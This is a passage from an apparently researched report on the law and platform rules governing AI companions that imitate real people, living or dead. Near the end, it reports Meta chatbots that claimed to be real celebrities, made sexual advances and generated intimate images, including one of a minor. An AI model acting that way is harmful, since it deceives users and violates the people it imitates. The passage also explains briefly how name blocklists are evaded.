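So the older, more general laws may protect the singer from a text-only persona better than the ones legislators wrote with AI in mind. Most of the laws in the table don't cover a persona that uses neither her name nor her voice. Her best option against such a persona would be California's common law and the reasoning in White's case.

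The NO FAKES bill would make companies liable for products whose main purpose is to replicate specific people without permission, or that they market for that purpose. This would cover the singer's app but not a general-purpose voice tool. Labelling the voice as AI would not be a defence. A company that sells such a product would owe at least $25,000, and an online service that had made no good-faith effort to comply could owe $750,000. The bill would also be treated as an intellectual property law for the purposes of Section 230, which would remove that section's immunity. Existing state laws such as the ELVIS Act would stay in place, according to Donaldson (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*.

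A living adult, such as a singer, could still license a companion that imitates her, but the licence would have to be in writing, include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and last no more than ten years. Permission to use her voice "in any media" would probably not be specific enough to cover a romantic chatbot.

The bill has exceptions for news, documentaries, criticism, satire and parody, but they don't apply to sexually explicit replicas. Critics consider the exceptions insufficient. The bill would make platforms remove material when someone complains, and platforms would run less legal risk by removing too much than by removing too little. In *Tell Congress*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Trendacosta (2026) called the bill another layer of internet censorship that fails to target the real privacy harms of AI replicas. The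 bill's treatment of companions supports part of that complaint, because it would cover a harmless singing impression but not a sexual text persona that causes a performer real trouble.

Congress has considered versions of the NO FAKES Act in 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the latest version on 18 June 2026. Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

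### The AI companion case in Beijing

A Chinese court has decided a case about AI companions that imitate a celebrity, and it addressed the argument that users are to blame. A public figure surnamed He sued the operator of a bookkeeping app in which users could create an "AI companion", give it a name and profile picture, and choose its relationship to them, such as boyfriend, brother or mother. Many users created companions based on He.

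Beijing Internet Court's *Top Ten Typical Cases in Five Categories* reports that the company's software grouped the companions named after He and recommended them to other users. The company also invited people to "train" the character by uploading phrases, pictures and animated images that suited him. Some users helped review these uploads, and the company could use AI to sort them into a collection for that character. The app used a much simpler system than a language model. When someone chatted with "He", it picked material from the collection that fitted the topic and his persona.

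The company argued that users had chosen the name, uploaded the pictures and written the replies. Its terms forbade them to infringe anyone's rights, and it had deleted the companion after He complained. An American website could make similar arguments under Section 230 and might well win on these facts, since users supplied so much of the content.

The Beijing court rejected them. It reasoned that a company isn't a neutral provider of technology if it builds its own purposes into rules and algorithms that determine what the product mainly does. According to *SPC Releases Typical Cases on Protection of Personality Rights* (Yu, 2022), the app's design had encouraged and organised the uploads, so the company was liable as a provider of the content. The court also thought a developer was better placed than ordinary users to get a celebrity's permission. It ordered the company to apologise and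 pay 203,000 yuan, about $30,000. The company appealed but withdrew, and in April 2022 China's Supreme People's Court included the case in a list of typical cases for other courts to learn from.

A company that lets a language model write the replies would have an even weaker defence under this reasoning, because it also supplies the words. The ruling gives less guidance about a general-purpose assistant that a user has privately told to imitate He, because its developer hasn't sorted personas by celebrity, recommended them to strangers or asked anyone to improve them.

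### What personality rights add

He won partly because the app used his name and picture, which American publicity law would also protect. But the court also found a violation of his "general personality rights", which protect interests based on personal freedom and dignity that the specific rights to a name or likeness don't fully cover. According to the court, a virtual version of someone can contain their "personality characteristics" as well as their name and image, all of which belong to that person. Davidson and Ng (2026), in *Beijing Internet Court Published Model AI-related Cases*, attribute this part of the ruling to the lifelike interaction between users and the virtual He.

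The Chinese approach comes closer to what people dislike about being imitated. China's Civil Code protects a person's likeness even if nobody uses it for profit, so the singer can complain that the company turned her into a girlfriend who never says no. Under the right of publicity, she has to explain what the company gained from her identity. The Chinese approach also gives a better basis for challenging a text-only persona, because a way of talking can be a personality characteristic. He's case doesn't settle that, though, since the companion that imitated him also used his name and face.

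The remedy differs too, because a singer who only wanted her licence fee would gain little from an apology. Someone like Vanniall, the performer whose persona accepted every advance, would never have sold a licence, so a public admission that the company had no right to do this might matter more to her than the fee.

A drawback of protecting dignity is that it is much harder to define than advertising. A politician could claim that a rude satirical chatbot offends his dignity, and he might be right. The right of publicity largely avoids this problem by focusing on commerce, but courts that protect personality more broadly need to leave room for criticism and jokes.

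India has no statute on personality rights, so its judges combine the constitutional rights to privacy and dignity with trademark and copyright law. In July 2024 the Bombay High Court ruled for the singer Arijit Singh against companies offering AI tools that could convert any voice into his. The court considered that making such a tool available without his permission violated his personality rights, so Singh didn't have to identify which users had made which recordings.

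Two months earlier, in *Jackie Shroff v. The Peppy Store*, the Delhi High Court temporarily prohibited an unlicensed AI chatbot that used attributes of the Bollywood actor Jackie Shroff's persona. Shroff had sued the chatbot's operator along with many sellers and other websites, and the court also temporarily prohibited unlicensed merchandise. But it refused to order the immediate removal of a YouTube video that celebrated Shroff's tough, witty replies in interviews, because it wanted to hear from the video's maker first and was concerned about restricting creative expression.

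Orders like this can help a celebrity within days, whereas Lehrman and Sage have waited years. But such orders are weaker precedents. The judge in Shroff's case ruled before a trial and without hearing from the chatbot's operator, so nobody had yet argued that the chatbot was fiction or parody, or that its users had written it.

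## What the law offers private people and the dead

Suppose the woman's ex-boyfriend learns that she has built a persona from his messages. His options depend partly on the country he lives in and partly on where she keeps the persona, such as on her own laptop, in a company's app, or on a site where anyone can talk to it.

The right of publicity is the singer's best claim, but it offers him little. It mainly covers commercial use, and the woman makes no money from him. A company that runs the persona earns a fee from her, but it doesn't use his name to attract customers. Even if he won, a court that measured his loss by the fee he could have charged would probably find that he lost almost nothing.

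### Data protection and the household exemption

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people whether or not they are famous and whether or not anyone profits. It covers information about any identifiable person, including the man's messages and the woman's description of how he argues. Whoever processes that information needs a legal basis, such as his consent, and he can ask for a copy or, in many cases, demand deletion.

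But the GDPR exempts people who use data for a "purely personal or household activity". When the European Commission first proposed this exemption in the 1990s, it gave the example of a personal electronic diary. Diaries often contain information about other people, but few of us would want a regulator to decide what we may write in them. A persona on the woman's laptop probably qualifies too, even if the man would mind it far more than he would mind a diary.

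She loses the exemption if she publishes the persona. In 2003 the EU's highest court held that the exemption didn't cover a web page that Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer, had put up about her fellow volunteers, because an indefinite number of people could read it. A persona on a public site is just as accessible, so the woman publishing it would need her own legal basis.

If a woman uses an app to imitate her ex-boyfriend, the household exemption may still protect her, but it doesn't protect the company. *Companionship without privacy* argues that most AI companions are unlawful under the GDPR, because any processing outside a household setting needs one of six legal bases. Most of these don't help a company that holds an ex's messages. He hasn't consented, and the company's contract is with his former girlfriend. The company would have to show that it has a legitimate interest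 in using the messages and that his interests don't outweigh it.

That would be difficult. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, considers whether people know that their data is online, and this man learned about the persona by chance. The company could strengthen its case by adding safeguards the law doesn't already require, such as deleting the original messages once the model has written a description. But a couple's messages usually mention someone's health or sex life, and the GDPR protects such information more strictly, so a legitimate interest isn't enough to process it.

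The man therefore has a strong legal position in principle, but he has to find the company first. He may then have to prove that he is the "Bear" in a stranger's account. The GDPR normally requires a company that gets someone's data from another person to inform the person the data is about, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A company that knows him only by a nickname would probably say that informing him is impossible. The United States has no general federal law of this kind, and California's privacy law applies to larger businesses, not to private individuals such as a former girlfriend.

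### Contextual integrity and the Apple Messages plugin

The household exemption depends on who uses the information and how far it spreads. Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity also considers the setting in which someone shared it. She describes a flow of information by five features: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. A patient tells a doctor about panic attacks on the understanding that the doctor may tell a specialist, but not the patient's boss. If the boss finds out, someone has broken the norms of medical care, even if the information is true. On this view, sharing a message with one person doesn't make it free for anyone to use, so the ex can object when a company receives texts that he willingly sent his girlfriend.

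OpenAI's August 2026 plugin for Apple Messages makes it much easier to pass on messages like these. Once the user installs it and grants several permissions, including access to the whole disk, ChatGPT can search years of texts on a Mac, summarise group chats, and draft and send replies. *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the other people in the chats get no notice and cannot refuse. The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to* points out that group chats make this worse because one member can expose what everyone else wrote.

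OpenAI told Sataua that ChatGPT reads messages only when a request requires them and doesn't build an index of the archive. By default, the resulting conversations stay on the user's Mac. If the user stores them in the cloud, any messages they contain go there too and may become part of ChatGPT's long-term memory of the user. Even when the conversations stay on the Mac, OpenAI still processes what the user asks ChatGPT to read, as the Freedom of the Press Foundation notes.

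The security expert Paul Walsh compared the plugin to spyware. Dave Richardson of the security company Lookout told Sataua that "spyware" was "a little too strong", since spyware works without the user's permission and this plugin is off by default. But users can give permission only for themselves. If a woman asks ChatGPT to read six years of her ex's texts and describe how he talks, her ex has not agreed to it.

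The Freedom of the Press Foundation calls this a problem of trust between people more than of technology, because a contact could always take screenshots and store them anywhere. No law or setting can make an untrustworthy reader safe. But few people would paste thousands of old messages into a chatbot by hand, and the plugin reduces that work to typing one request.

A more basic objection to contextual integrity is that expectations change. If most people start letting assistants read their messages, a man who texts his girlfriend in 2030 may have to expect that her assistant will read his texts. Nissenbaum answers by asking whether the new practice serves the purpose of the setting. Couples text partly so that they can be frank with each other, and they may be less frank if they expect software to keep and imitate their words.

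Apple could add the consent step that Wellyanto and colleagues want from messaging platforms. But OpenAI didn't need Apple's cooperation for the ChatGPT plugin, which uses features already in the Mac's operating system.

### Privacy claims against the maker

The man could also sue the woman for invading his privacy, but most of the privacy claims American courts recognise are hard to apply to a chatbot used in private. Intrusion covers people who break into someone's private affairs, for example by hacking an account, but he sent her the messages himself. Public disclosure of private facts requires her to tell the public, or so many people that the public is bound to hear, and only she sees what the chatbot on her laptop writes. In states that recognise it, "false light", a claim over highly offensive false impressions, also requires publicity.

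A publicly available persona could meet these conditions. If it reveals his psychiatric treatment to strangers, he has a plausible claim for disclosure of private facts, and if it makes up an affair, he may have one for false light or defamation. Either way, he needs evidence of what it told people, so he should save the conversations before asking the site to delete the persona.

European courts have been readier to protect what partners tell each other. In the 1960s an English court stopped the Duke of Argyll from publishing secrets that his former wife had confided to him during their marriage. The duty to keep a partner's secrets can therefore outlast the relationship, although the case concerned publishing them in a newspaper rather than entering them into a computer.

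A German case from 2015 comes closer to the private persona. A photographer had kept intimate pictures and films of his former partner, most of which she had agreed to at the time. Although he hadn't published them, Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld an order to delete them, because merely having them gave him a kind of power over her that she no longer accepted. He could keep the ordinary pictures in which she was dressed.

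By analogy, the ex might persuade a German court to order the deletion of a sexual persona that only the woman uses. He would have more trouble getting a persona that chats about films deleted. Neither argument has been tested, and a judge might decide that a text persona doesn't expose him the way a photograph does. But the ruling shows that a court can protect a private person before anything has leaked.

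### Copyright in one's own messages

Copyright law is fairly clear that the recipient of a letter owns the paper, while the writer owns the copyright in the words. The same rule should apply to texts, though LD treats the ownership of old texts as a grey area in *Turning Your Ex into AI*, a post about ex.skill.

The novelist J. D. Salinger relied on this rule in the 1980s, when a biographer quoted and closely paraphrased his unpublished letters. The recipients or their heirs had given the letters to university libraries, where anyone could read them, but in 1987 a federal appeals court blocked the biography in that form. Congress later made clear that using an unpublished work can still be fair use, the American exception for purposes such as criticism and research, so a similar biographer might do better today.

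The man's copyright covers only messages with some originality, such as a long, funny account of a camping trip, and not "on my way." Building the persona with retrieval or fine-tuning involves copying his messages, but the woman may copy nothing if she types a description of him from memory, because copyright doesn't protect facts about a person or their way of talking. She can also use her own half of the conversation as she likes.

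Even where she has copied his messages, suing her may not be worth the money. In the United States he would normally have to register the messages first, and if he registered them only after the copying began, he couldn't claim the fixed sums the law otherwise allows. He could claim only his actual losses, and his old texts have no market value. She could also argue that her private copying is fair use.

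Copyright is more useful against a public persona. The person being imitated can send the site a takedown notice without registering anything, and a site that ignores the notice risks losing its own legal protection. But the notice covers only his own words, so if the site removes the messages he wrote and leaves the written description of the character, the persona will still work.

### Harassment and impersonation

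Whether harassment law applies depends on what the woman does to him and, often, on what she intends. The US federal cyberstalking law requires a course of conduct that causes, or is likely to cause, serious fear or distress, and an intent to harass, intimidate or do something similar. A woman who talks to a persona on her laptop because she misses her ex has no such intent. If she repeatedly sends him its declarations of love after he has asked her to stop, a court could see that as harassment, and it wouldn't matter much that an AI wrote them.

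Prosecutors used this law against James Florence, whose chatbots invited strangers to a woman's home. Some places also prohibit impersonation. California makes it a crime to impersonate a real person online without consent in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone, if others would reasonably believe the impersonation. A chatbot clearly labeled as AI would probably not meet that last condition, even if its maker meant harm.

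The table summarises how the ex's claims change with the location of the persona.

| Claim | On the woman's laptop | In a company's app | On a public site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right of publicity | Very weak | Weak unless the company uses his name to sell the app | Weak unless the site profits from his name |
| EU data protection | The household exemption probably applies | The company needs a legal basis | The maker and the site both need one |
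| American privacy claims | Very weak | Weak unless his secrets get out | Possible if it reveals secrets or spreads falsehoods |
| Copyright | Only if she copied original messages, and worth little | The same, though he can also complain to the company | A takedown notice can remove copied messages |
| Harassment | Only if she uses it against him | Only if she uses it against him | Strong if she means it to harm him |

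### Which rights end at death

The daughter's father would lose most of these claims when he died. In England and the United States, nobody can sue for defamation of a dead person. Defamation law protects people who can suffer from losing their reputation, and the dead cannot testify about whether a story is true. The rule also protects historians from being sued by descendants over unflattering statements about the dead. If a persona of the father told visitors that he used to steal from his employer, his family could sue only if the story also made accusations against them.

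Some countries make exceptions. Existing Danish law allows a case over defamation of someone who died less than 20 years ago, according to the notes to Denmark's *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*. It also punishes unjustified disclosure of communications about a dead person's private affairs. Both rules could apply to a griefbot that repeats or invents family secrets in public.

The GDPR doesn't protect the data of dead people, but its preamble lets member states make their own rules. Denmark applies its data protection law for ten years after a death. French law lets people leave instructions about what should happen to their data, while Spain and Italy let relatives exercise some of the dead person's rights. A griefbot company with customers across Europe may therefore have to delete a father's messages in one country but not in another.

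A dead father's messages also contain data about people who are still alive. If he texted his daughter about her aunt's divorce, the aunt keeps her own rights under the GDPR and can object to a company using those passages in a chatbot that imitates him. She could demand that the company remove the passages about her divorce, but she could not demand that it shut down the chatbot.

Copyright usually lasts for 70 years after the writer's death and passes to the heirs. A daughter who inherits everything can copy her father's messages because she now owns the copyright. If she shares it with a brother who hates the idea of a griefbot, he can raise the same objection as Salinger. Copyright is one of the few rights that survive the death of someone who was never famous, and hardly anyone thinks of it when sorting out a parent's estate.

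### Rights in a dead celebrity's identity

Many American states let heirs control the commercial use of a famous person's identity. In California, the right lasts 70 years and heirs can sell or license it. It applies if the person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness had commercial value at death or gained it because of the death. Chauvet and Jarquin (2024) explain in *How Suit Over an AI George Carlin May Lead to Legislation* that the statute exempted plays, books, musical compositions, audiovisual works and several other kinds of work, along with advertisements for them.

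In January 2024 the podcast Dudesy released *I'm Glad I'm Dead*, an hour-long special in an imitation of the voice of George Carlin, the comedian who died in 2008. The podcast presented the special as the work of an AI. Carlin's estate sued under copyright law and California's publicity law. It alleged that the makers had copied five decades of his routines into a training set, promoted the special with AI images that resembled him, and used it to sell merchandise and subscriptions.

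The exemption for audiovisual works could have weakened the estate's case, but the parties settled in April 2024 before any court decided the question. The podcasters agreed to take the special down permanently and not to use Carlin's image, voice or likeness again without the estate's approval. A spokeswoman for one of them had said that a human, Chad Kultgen, wrote the whole script. If so, the copyright claim about training an AI on Carlin's routines would have been much harder to prove, but the complaint about imitating his voice would have remained.

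California narrowed the exemption later that year. Since 2025, anyone who uses a digital replica of such a person's voice or likeness in an expressive audiovisual work or sound recording needs consent from whoever holds the rights, and otherwise owes at least $10,000. The amendment has exceptions for news, documentary and historical works, criticism, satire and parody. A new special like Dudesy's would be easier to challenge, but a company might still argue that an open-ended private conversation with a companion isn't an "audiovisual work". If the companion communicates only by text, the heirs would have to rely on the older rule about using a dead person's name to sell products.

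New York's statute is narrower. It covers only people who died after it took effect in May 2021 and were living in the state when they died. They must have been professional performers or had identities with commercial value. The right lasts 40 years. The original version prohibited digital replicas of dead performers in certain scripted works and musical performances if the public was likely to think someone had authorised them, but a conspicuous disclaimer could prevent liability. An amendment signed in December 2025 tightened these rules and put more weight on consent from heirs or executors.

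Where someone lived can decide whether their heirs have any right to control their image. Marilyn Monroe died in Los Angeles in 1962, but in 2012 a federal appeals court treated New York as her legal home. Her heirs therefore couldn't use California's law to control her image, and New York had no such right when she died.

Tennessee's law was largely a response to disputes over Elvis Presley. After he died in 1977, companies fought over who could sell souvenirs of him, and in 1980 a federal appeals court decided that his right of publicity had ended when he died. In 1984, the state legislature created a right that heirs keep for ten years, and then for as long as they continue to use it commercially, with no final date. The ELVIS Act later extended the right to voices.

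On 6 November 2026, Presley's estate and other rights holders sued the AI music generator Suno under that act and copyright law. They submitted nearly 50 recorded examples, according to *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator* (Henderson, 2026). They want damages, a court order to stop, and the destruction of unauthorised copies, including those in datasets. Suno replied that it doesn't allow prompts that name specific artists and that it uses outside services to screen uploaded audio and lyrics.

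The case matters to AI companion companies because Suno makes a general tool. If the plaintiffs win on the likeness claim, a developer could be liable for a dead singer's voice even if it never advertised him and tried to block his name. If they win only on copyright, the judgment would have little bearing on a persona that chats in Presley's manner without copying his songs.

| Law | Whom it protects | How long after death |
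|---|---|---|
| California's publicity statute | People whose identity had commercial value at death or because of it | 70 years |
| New York's publicity statute | Performers and others with a commercially valuable identity who lived in the state | 40 years |
| Tennessee's publicity statute | Anyone | 10 years, then while commercial use continues |
| Denmark's draft law | Anyone | 50 years |

### Denmark's proposal

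A Danish bill would protect everyone, famous or not, from realistic digital imitations. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, put it before parliament on 8 October 2026 and said she hoped it would take effect around the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). It still needed parliament's approval, according to The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026). Earlier plans had put the start date in March and then July.

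The *Draft act*, an earlier version that Denmark sent to the European Commission, would ban making such imitations available to the public without consent. Protection would last until 50 years after the year the imitated person died. The draft covers the dead on the grounds that imitations can hurt survivors and that people can use them to spread misinformation.

The law covers "personal physical characteristics" such as appearance, voice and movements. A text-only persona has none of these, however well it imitates someone's sense of humour. The imitation must also be realistic enough for people to confuse it with the real person, and according to the notes, a clear label makes this less likely. The law might therefore not cover a griefbot that speaks in a father's cloned voice if it is clearly labelled as AI, even if he never agreed to it.

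The draft also would not restrict private use. According to its notes, people could still show a realistic imitation at a private party. The daughter could use her father's cloned voice at home, and the woman could use her ex's. If either put the persona on a public site, she would have to prove that the imitated person had consented. A living person could withdraw consent at any time, but only for future publication. A breach would not be a crime, but the imitated person could claim compensation.

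The main aim of Denmark's proposed rule is to get material removed quickly. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to handle reports of illegal content, but the person reporting it must explain why it is illegal. Karttunen (2026) writes in *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that a specific Danish rule would make that explanation easier. But large platforms would have to block the material only in Denmark. Some experts told lawmakers to concentrate on enforcing existing rules, because laws on identity theft, data protection and marketing already cover part of the problem.

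The proposal is unusual for copyright law, which normally protects what people create, not their faces. European personality rights have traditionally been defensive and impossible to transfer, and Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026) describes the Danish approach as a significant departure from that tradition. The draft would let people transfer, by agreement, the right to use an imitation later. That could help an actor who wants to license her voice, but also a company that hides a broad licence in its terms.

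The draft has a separate rule for performers, and the Commission objected to how long its protection lasts. EU law protects a performance for 50 years after it takes place, not for 50 years after the performer dies, COMMUNIA (2026) reported. That objection doesn't directly concern the rule for ordinary people. The exception for satire may cause more trouble in practice. It covers satire, parody and criticism unless they amount to misinformation that seriously endangers others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). Stampe expects the courts to decide where that limit lies.

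France took a harsher approach in 2024 by making it a crime to share AI-generated pictures, video or audio of someone without their consent. Sharing them through an online service can bring two years in prison and a €45,000 fine, according to Euronews (2025). Like Denmark's proposal, the French law doesn't cover a persona that communicates only in text.

### Who can object for someone who was never famous

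California's and New York's statutes don't help the family of a dead bus driver whose name had no commercial value. Tennessee's statute covers everyone, and the rights it grants pass to heirs, but it deals with advertising and publication. A son who wanted to stop his sister from using a private griefbot of their father would still have to show that the law covers her conversations with it.

China's Civil Code gives relatives a much clearer role. If someone violates a dead person's name, likeness, reputation, honour or privacy, the spouse, children and parents can sue. If none of them are alive, other close relatives can. The rule applies whether or not the dead person was a celebrity. Qiao Renliang's parents could have used it against the fans' avatar of their son.

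In Germany, publishing anyone's picture generally requires their relatives' consent for ten years after their death. German courts also recognise a dead person's basic claim to respect. A crude persona that uses a dead father's photograph could break both rules if it is made public. A respectful one kept private probably doesn't break either.

In the United States, relatives of the dead mostly have to show that they were wronged themselves. They can sue someone who deliberately causes them severe emotional distress, but the conduct must be outrageous, and a stranger making a persona out of curiosity may not meet that standard. When Drew Crecente found a persona of his murdered daughter, Character.AI deleted it, so no court considered whether he had a claim.

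One California case gives families some hope. Nicole Catsouras died in a car crash in 2006, aged 18, and two highway patrol employees allegedly sent out photographs of her body, which spread online. An appeals court decided in 2010 that her family could sue for invasion of their own privacy as well as for emotional distress. A lawyer could argue that a persona of a murdered child hurts parents in a similar way. That argument may well fail, because the photographs showed a real death that the family had good reason to keep private, whereas a persona may consist of a public name, a yearbook picture and made-up details.

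None of these rules settles a disagreement within a family. If a daughter finds a griefbot of her dead father comforting and her brother finds it grotesque, a rule that gives "the relatives" a say gives it to both. China's code lets either child sue, but the court would still have to decide whether the griefbot violates their father's dignity, and it would hear opposite evidence from the two people who knew him best.

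### Wills and service contracts

People can prevent some of these disputes by leaving instructions. The legal scholars Edina Harbinja, Lilian Edwards and Marisa McVey have proposed a "do not bot me" clause for wills. At present such a clause may not be binding, because a will disposes of what someone owns, and a father doesn't own the phone on which his daughter keeps his texts.

A man who doesn't want to be turned into a griefbot after he dies can make that wish harder to ignore. If he leaves his sister the copyright in his messages, she can object when anyone copies them into a griefbot. He could also leave his daughter some money on condition that she doesn't make one, which gives whoever would otherwise receive the money a reason to check. Neither method would stop his daughter from typing a description of him into a chatbot from memory.

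Celebrities have more rights to pass on when they die. Robin Williams, who died in 2014, left the rights to his name and likeness to a charitable foundation and restricted their use for 25 years. The restriction is binding because California recognises these rights and the foundation can enforce them.

Under a model law that nearly every American state has adopted, a provider doesn't have to show an executor the content of a dead person's messages unless that person agreed, in a will or through an online setting. If the two conflict, the setting overrides the will. Someone who doesn't want a griefbot made of them can therefore keep the executor out of the main archive by leaving that permission off, though friends will still have their own copies.

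In 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that the parents of a 15-year-old girl who had died under a train could open her Facebook account, because they had inherited her contract with Facebook. They wanted to find out whether she had killed herself. Under the same rule, an heir would have access to thousands of messages from which to build a persona, including those the dead person's friends had written in confidence.

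For someone who wants a griefbot, a contract with the company can be more precise than a will. It can name who may talk to the persona, prohibit advertising, set an end date and require deletion if the company is sold. It should also specify who can enforce or cancel it, so that relatives aren't left unable to cancel it, like Henry's children in Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska's story.

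## What platforms and regulators require, and what is enforced

Few people who object to a persona will sue. They are more likely to complain to the company that hosts it, and the result depends on that company's rules and how strictly it enforces them. Governments have begun to regulate companion services, but mainly to protect users, so the new laws often do little for the people imitated.

### The companies' written rules

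Character.AI's community guidelines forbid users to impersonate public figures or private individuals, or to use someone's name or likeness without permission. Taken literally, this bans nearly every celebrity persona on the site, yet Lee and Joseph found that such personas had drawn billions of chats. In practice, the rule seems to give the company a reason to delete a persona after a complaint, without stopping anyone from publishing one.

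OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibit using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. This clause probably doesn't prohibit a woman from asking ChatGPT to talk like her ex, because she knows she is talking to software. OpenAI was stricter in 2021, when it cut off Project December over imitation without consent, even though that site's customers also knew they were talking to software. Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy bans violating people's privacy or identity rights and using its models to convince someone that they are talking to a human. Both companies also have separate rules for how their models should behave.

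Replika sells an invented companion, but the user chooses its name and can tell it how to behave. One of the mourners Xygkou and colleagues interviewed used his Replika partly as a stand-in for his half-sister. To prevent this, a company would have to read what users tell their companions and work out which of the people described are real.

The voice-cloning firm ElevenLabs requires permission from the person whose voice a customer copies. For its most realistic clones, it has the speaker read a text aloud and compares the two voices. For quick clones made from a short recording, customers have only had to tick a box confirming that they have the right to use it, which a stalker could do as easily as a daughter with a voicemail from her father. Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning products in 2025 and found that four of them, including those of ElevenLabs and Lovo, had no meaningful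 technical check on consent.

| Service | Whose agreement it requires | Public figures and the dead |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | The imitated person's | The rule covers public figures, and the site has deleted personas of dead teenagers |
| Meta's AI Studio | Bans "direct impersonation" | In 2025 Meta accepted celebrity personas that it had labelled as parodies |
| OpenAI | The imitated person's, if the result could pass as authentic | The same test applies to celebrities |
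| ElevenLabs | The speaker's | Blocks the voices of some politicians and licenses those of some dead actors from their estates |
| HereAfter AI | The imitated person records the answers | A dead person appears only if they made recordings in life |
| Project December | The customer writes the description, with no step for the imitated person | Invites customers to simulate the dead |

The two griefbot services at the bottom of the table differ because of how they work. HereAfter AI can't produce a persona unless the person being imitated records it, which protects people better than a rule that someone has to enforce. But this excludes most of the dead, who recorded nothing.

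### From complaint to removal

Character.AI quickly removed a persona of Drew Crecente's murdered daughter after he complained. He could point to a public page with her full name and photograph, and the company could check it against its own rule without settling any legal question. His brother's public post may also have helped.

Deleting a page doesn't stop someone from making another. When enforcement relies on complaints, a bereaved parent such as Megan Garcia, whose son had several personas that imitated him on the same site, has to keep searching for their child's name.

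Someone with a weaker case than Crecente's may face a dispute with the persona's maker. CTILS's *Analysis of China’s Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) explains that under China's Civil Code, a platform that receives a complaint must forward it to the maker and take necessary measures, such as removing the material or blocking links to it. If the maker replies that the persona infringes nobody's rights, the platform passes the reply to the person who complained, who must then go to the authorities or to court to keep the persona down. This lets an honest satirist respond, but the person imitated may have to identify themselves to the stranger who is imitating them.

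The strictest removal deadline in the United States applies only to sexual images. Since 19 May 2026, the federal Take It Down Act has given platforms 48 hours from a valid request to remove intimate pictures and videos published without the subject's consent. The law covers AI-made images that look real, but not sexual role-play that is only text. Vanniall, the performer whom Meta's assistant imitated, therefore couldn't have used it against the words of the role-play.

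### Why name filters miss so much

Character.AI has said that it uses blocklists, which it regularly expands, to catch forbidden characters. The simplest kind of blocklist rejects a new persona only if its name exactly matches an entry. It would block "Taylor Swift" but miss "Tailor Swift", "Tay S." or a description of her that doesn't include her name.

A filter can also reject near matches by counting how many letters someone would have to change, add or remove to turn one name into the other. "Tailor Swift" is one change away from "Taylor Swift". A filter that rejects anything up to two changes away catches more misspellings, but it also blocks a man called Tyler Swift and still lets "Tay S." through. Checking the profile picture for the singer's face would help, but not if the maker uploads a drawing of a guitar.

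Private people are harder to protect by blocking names because their names aren't on any list. If a woman asked a site to block her name, the block would also affect everyone who shares it, and a former boyfriend could still avoid it by calling the persona "Bear". Even a moderator who read the persona's description might not realise that it imitates a real person, because a good description of an ex looks much like one of an invented partner.

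Private personas also get fewer complaints, because only the user sees them. To protect an ex, a company could scan private conversations for signs that a persona imitates a real person, but it would have to read much of what its users write in confidence.

Companion companies can't enforce their rules on tools that people run at home. Someone who has downloaded an open model and a copy of ex.skill doesn't need an account with one of these companies, and no moderator would see the chats. GitHub could remove the original project, but that wouldn't delete the copies already on people's computers. If the tool sends the messages to a commercial model instead, that model's developer could still refuse to answer or close the account.

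### Meta's flirting celebrities

Reuters provided the clearest test of a company's rules in August 2025, when it reported finding dozens of chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp that imitated celebrities without permission, including Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway and Selena Gomez. Over several weeks of testing, the chatbots often insisted they were the real people, made sexual advances and suggested meeting up. When a tester asked for intimate pictures, chatbots imitating adult women produced realistic images of those women in bathtubs or lingerie.

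Users had made many of these personas with Meta's chatbot-building tool. A persona of the actor Walker Scobell, then 16, was also open to the public. When asked for a picture of him at the beach, the chatbot generated a lifelike image of the boy without a shirt and added, "Pretty cute, huh?"

A Meta employee who worked on the company's generative AI products made at least three of the celebrity personas, two of Swift and one of the racing driver Lewis Hamilton. Meta said she made her chatbots for product testing, but they were open to the public, and their counters showed more than 10 million user interactions. That total included her invented characters, so it doesn't measure the popularity of the three celebrity personas alone. Since an employee made these personas, it is hard to attribute them to a failure to notice what users were doing.

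Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the tools shouldn't have produced intimate pictures of adult celebrities or any pictures of child celebrities, and blamed the lingerie images on poor enforcement of the company's policies. He said Meta banned "direct impersonation" but allowed celebrity characters if the company labelled them as parodies. Reuters found that some had no label. Meta deleted about a dozen personas shortly before Reuters published its story.

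The parody label was a poor defence even where Meta had applied it. One Swift chatbot suggested writing a love story about the tester "and a certain blonde singer", which offered a romance with Swift rather than a parody of her. Mark Lemley, a law professor, doubted that the chatbots would qualify for the legal exception that protects new creative works.

Meta's rule changes have mainly concerned teenagers. On the day Reuters published these findings, Meta responded to an earlier Reuters story by saying it would train its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers and would limit which characters they could use. In January 2026, it announced that it was pausing teenagers' access to AI characters until a new version was ready. These changes reduce the risk that a child will become attached to a chatbot imitating a star, but they don't give adult stars more control over who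 imitates them. For example, there was no public chatbot for Vanniall to report, because Meta's assistant had made up its sexual persona of her in a private chat.

### China's rules on companion services

China has gone further than any other country in regulating AI companions nationally. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued Interim Measures for humanlike AI services in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The measures cover services for the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and communication style and provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research are exempt unless they involve such interaction.

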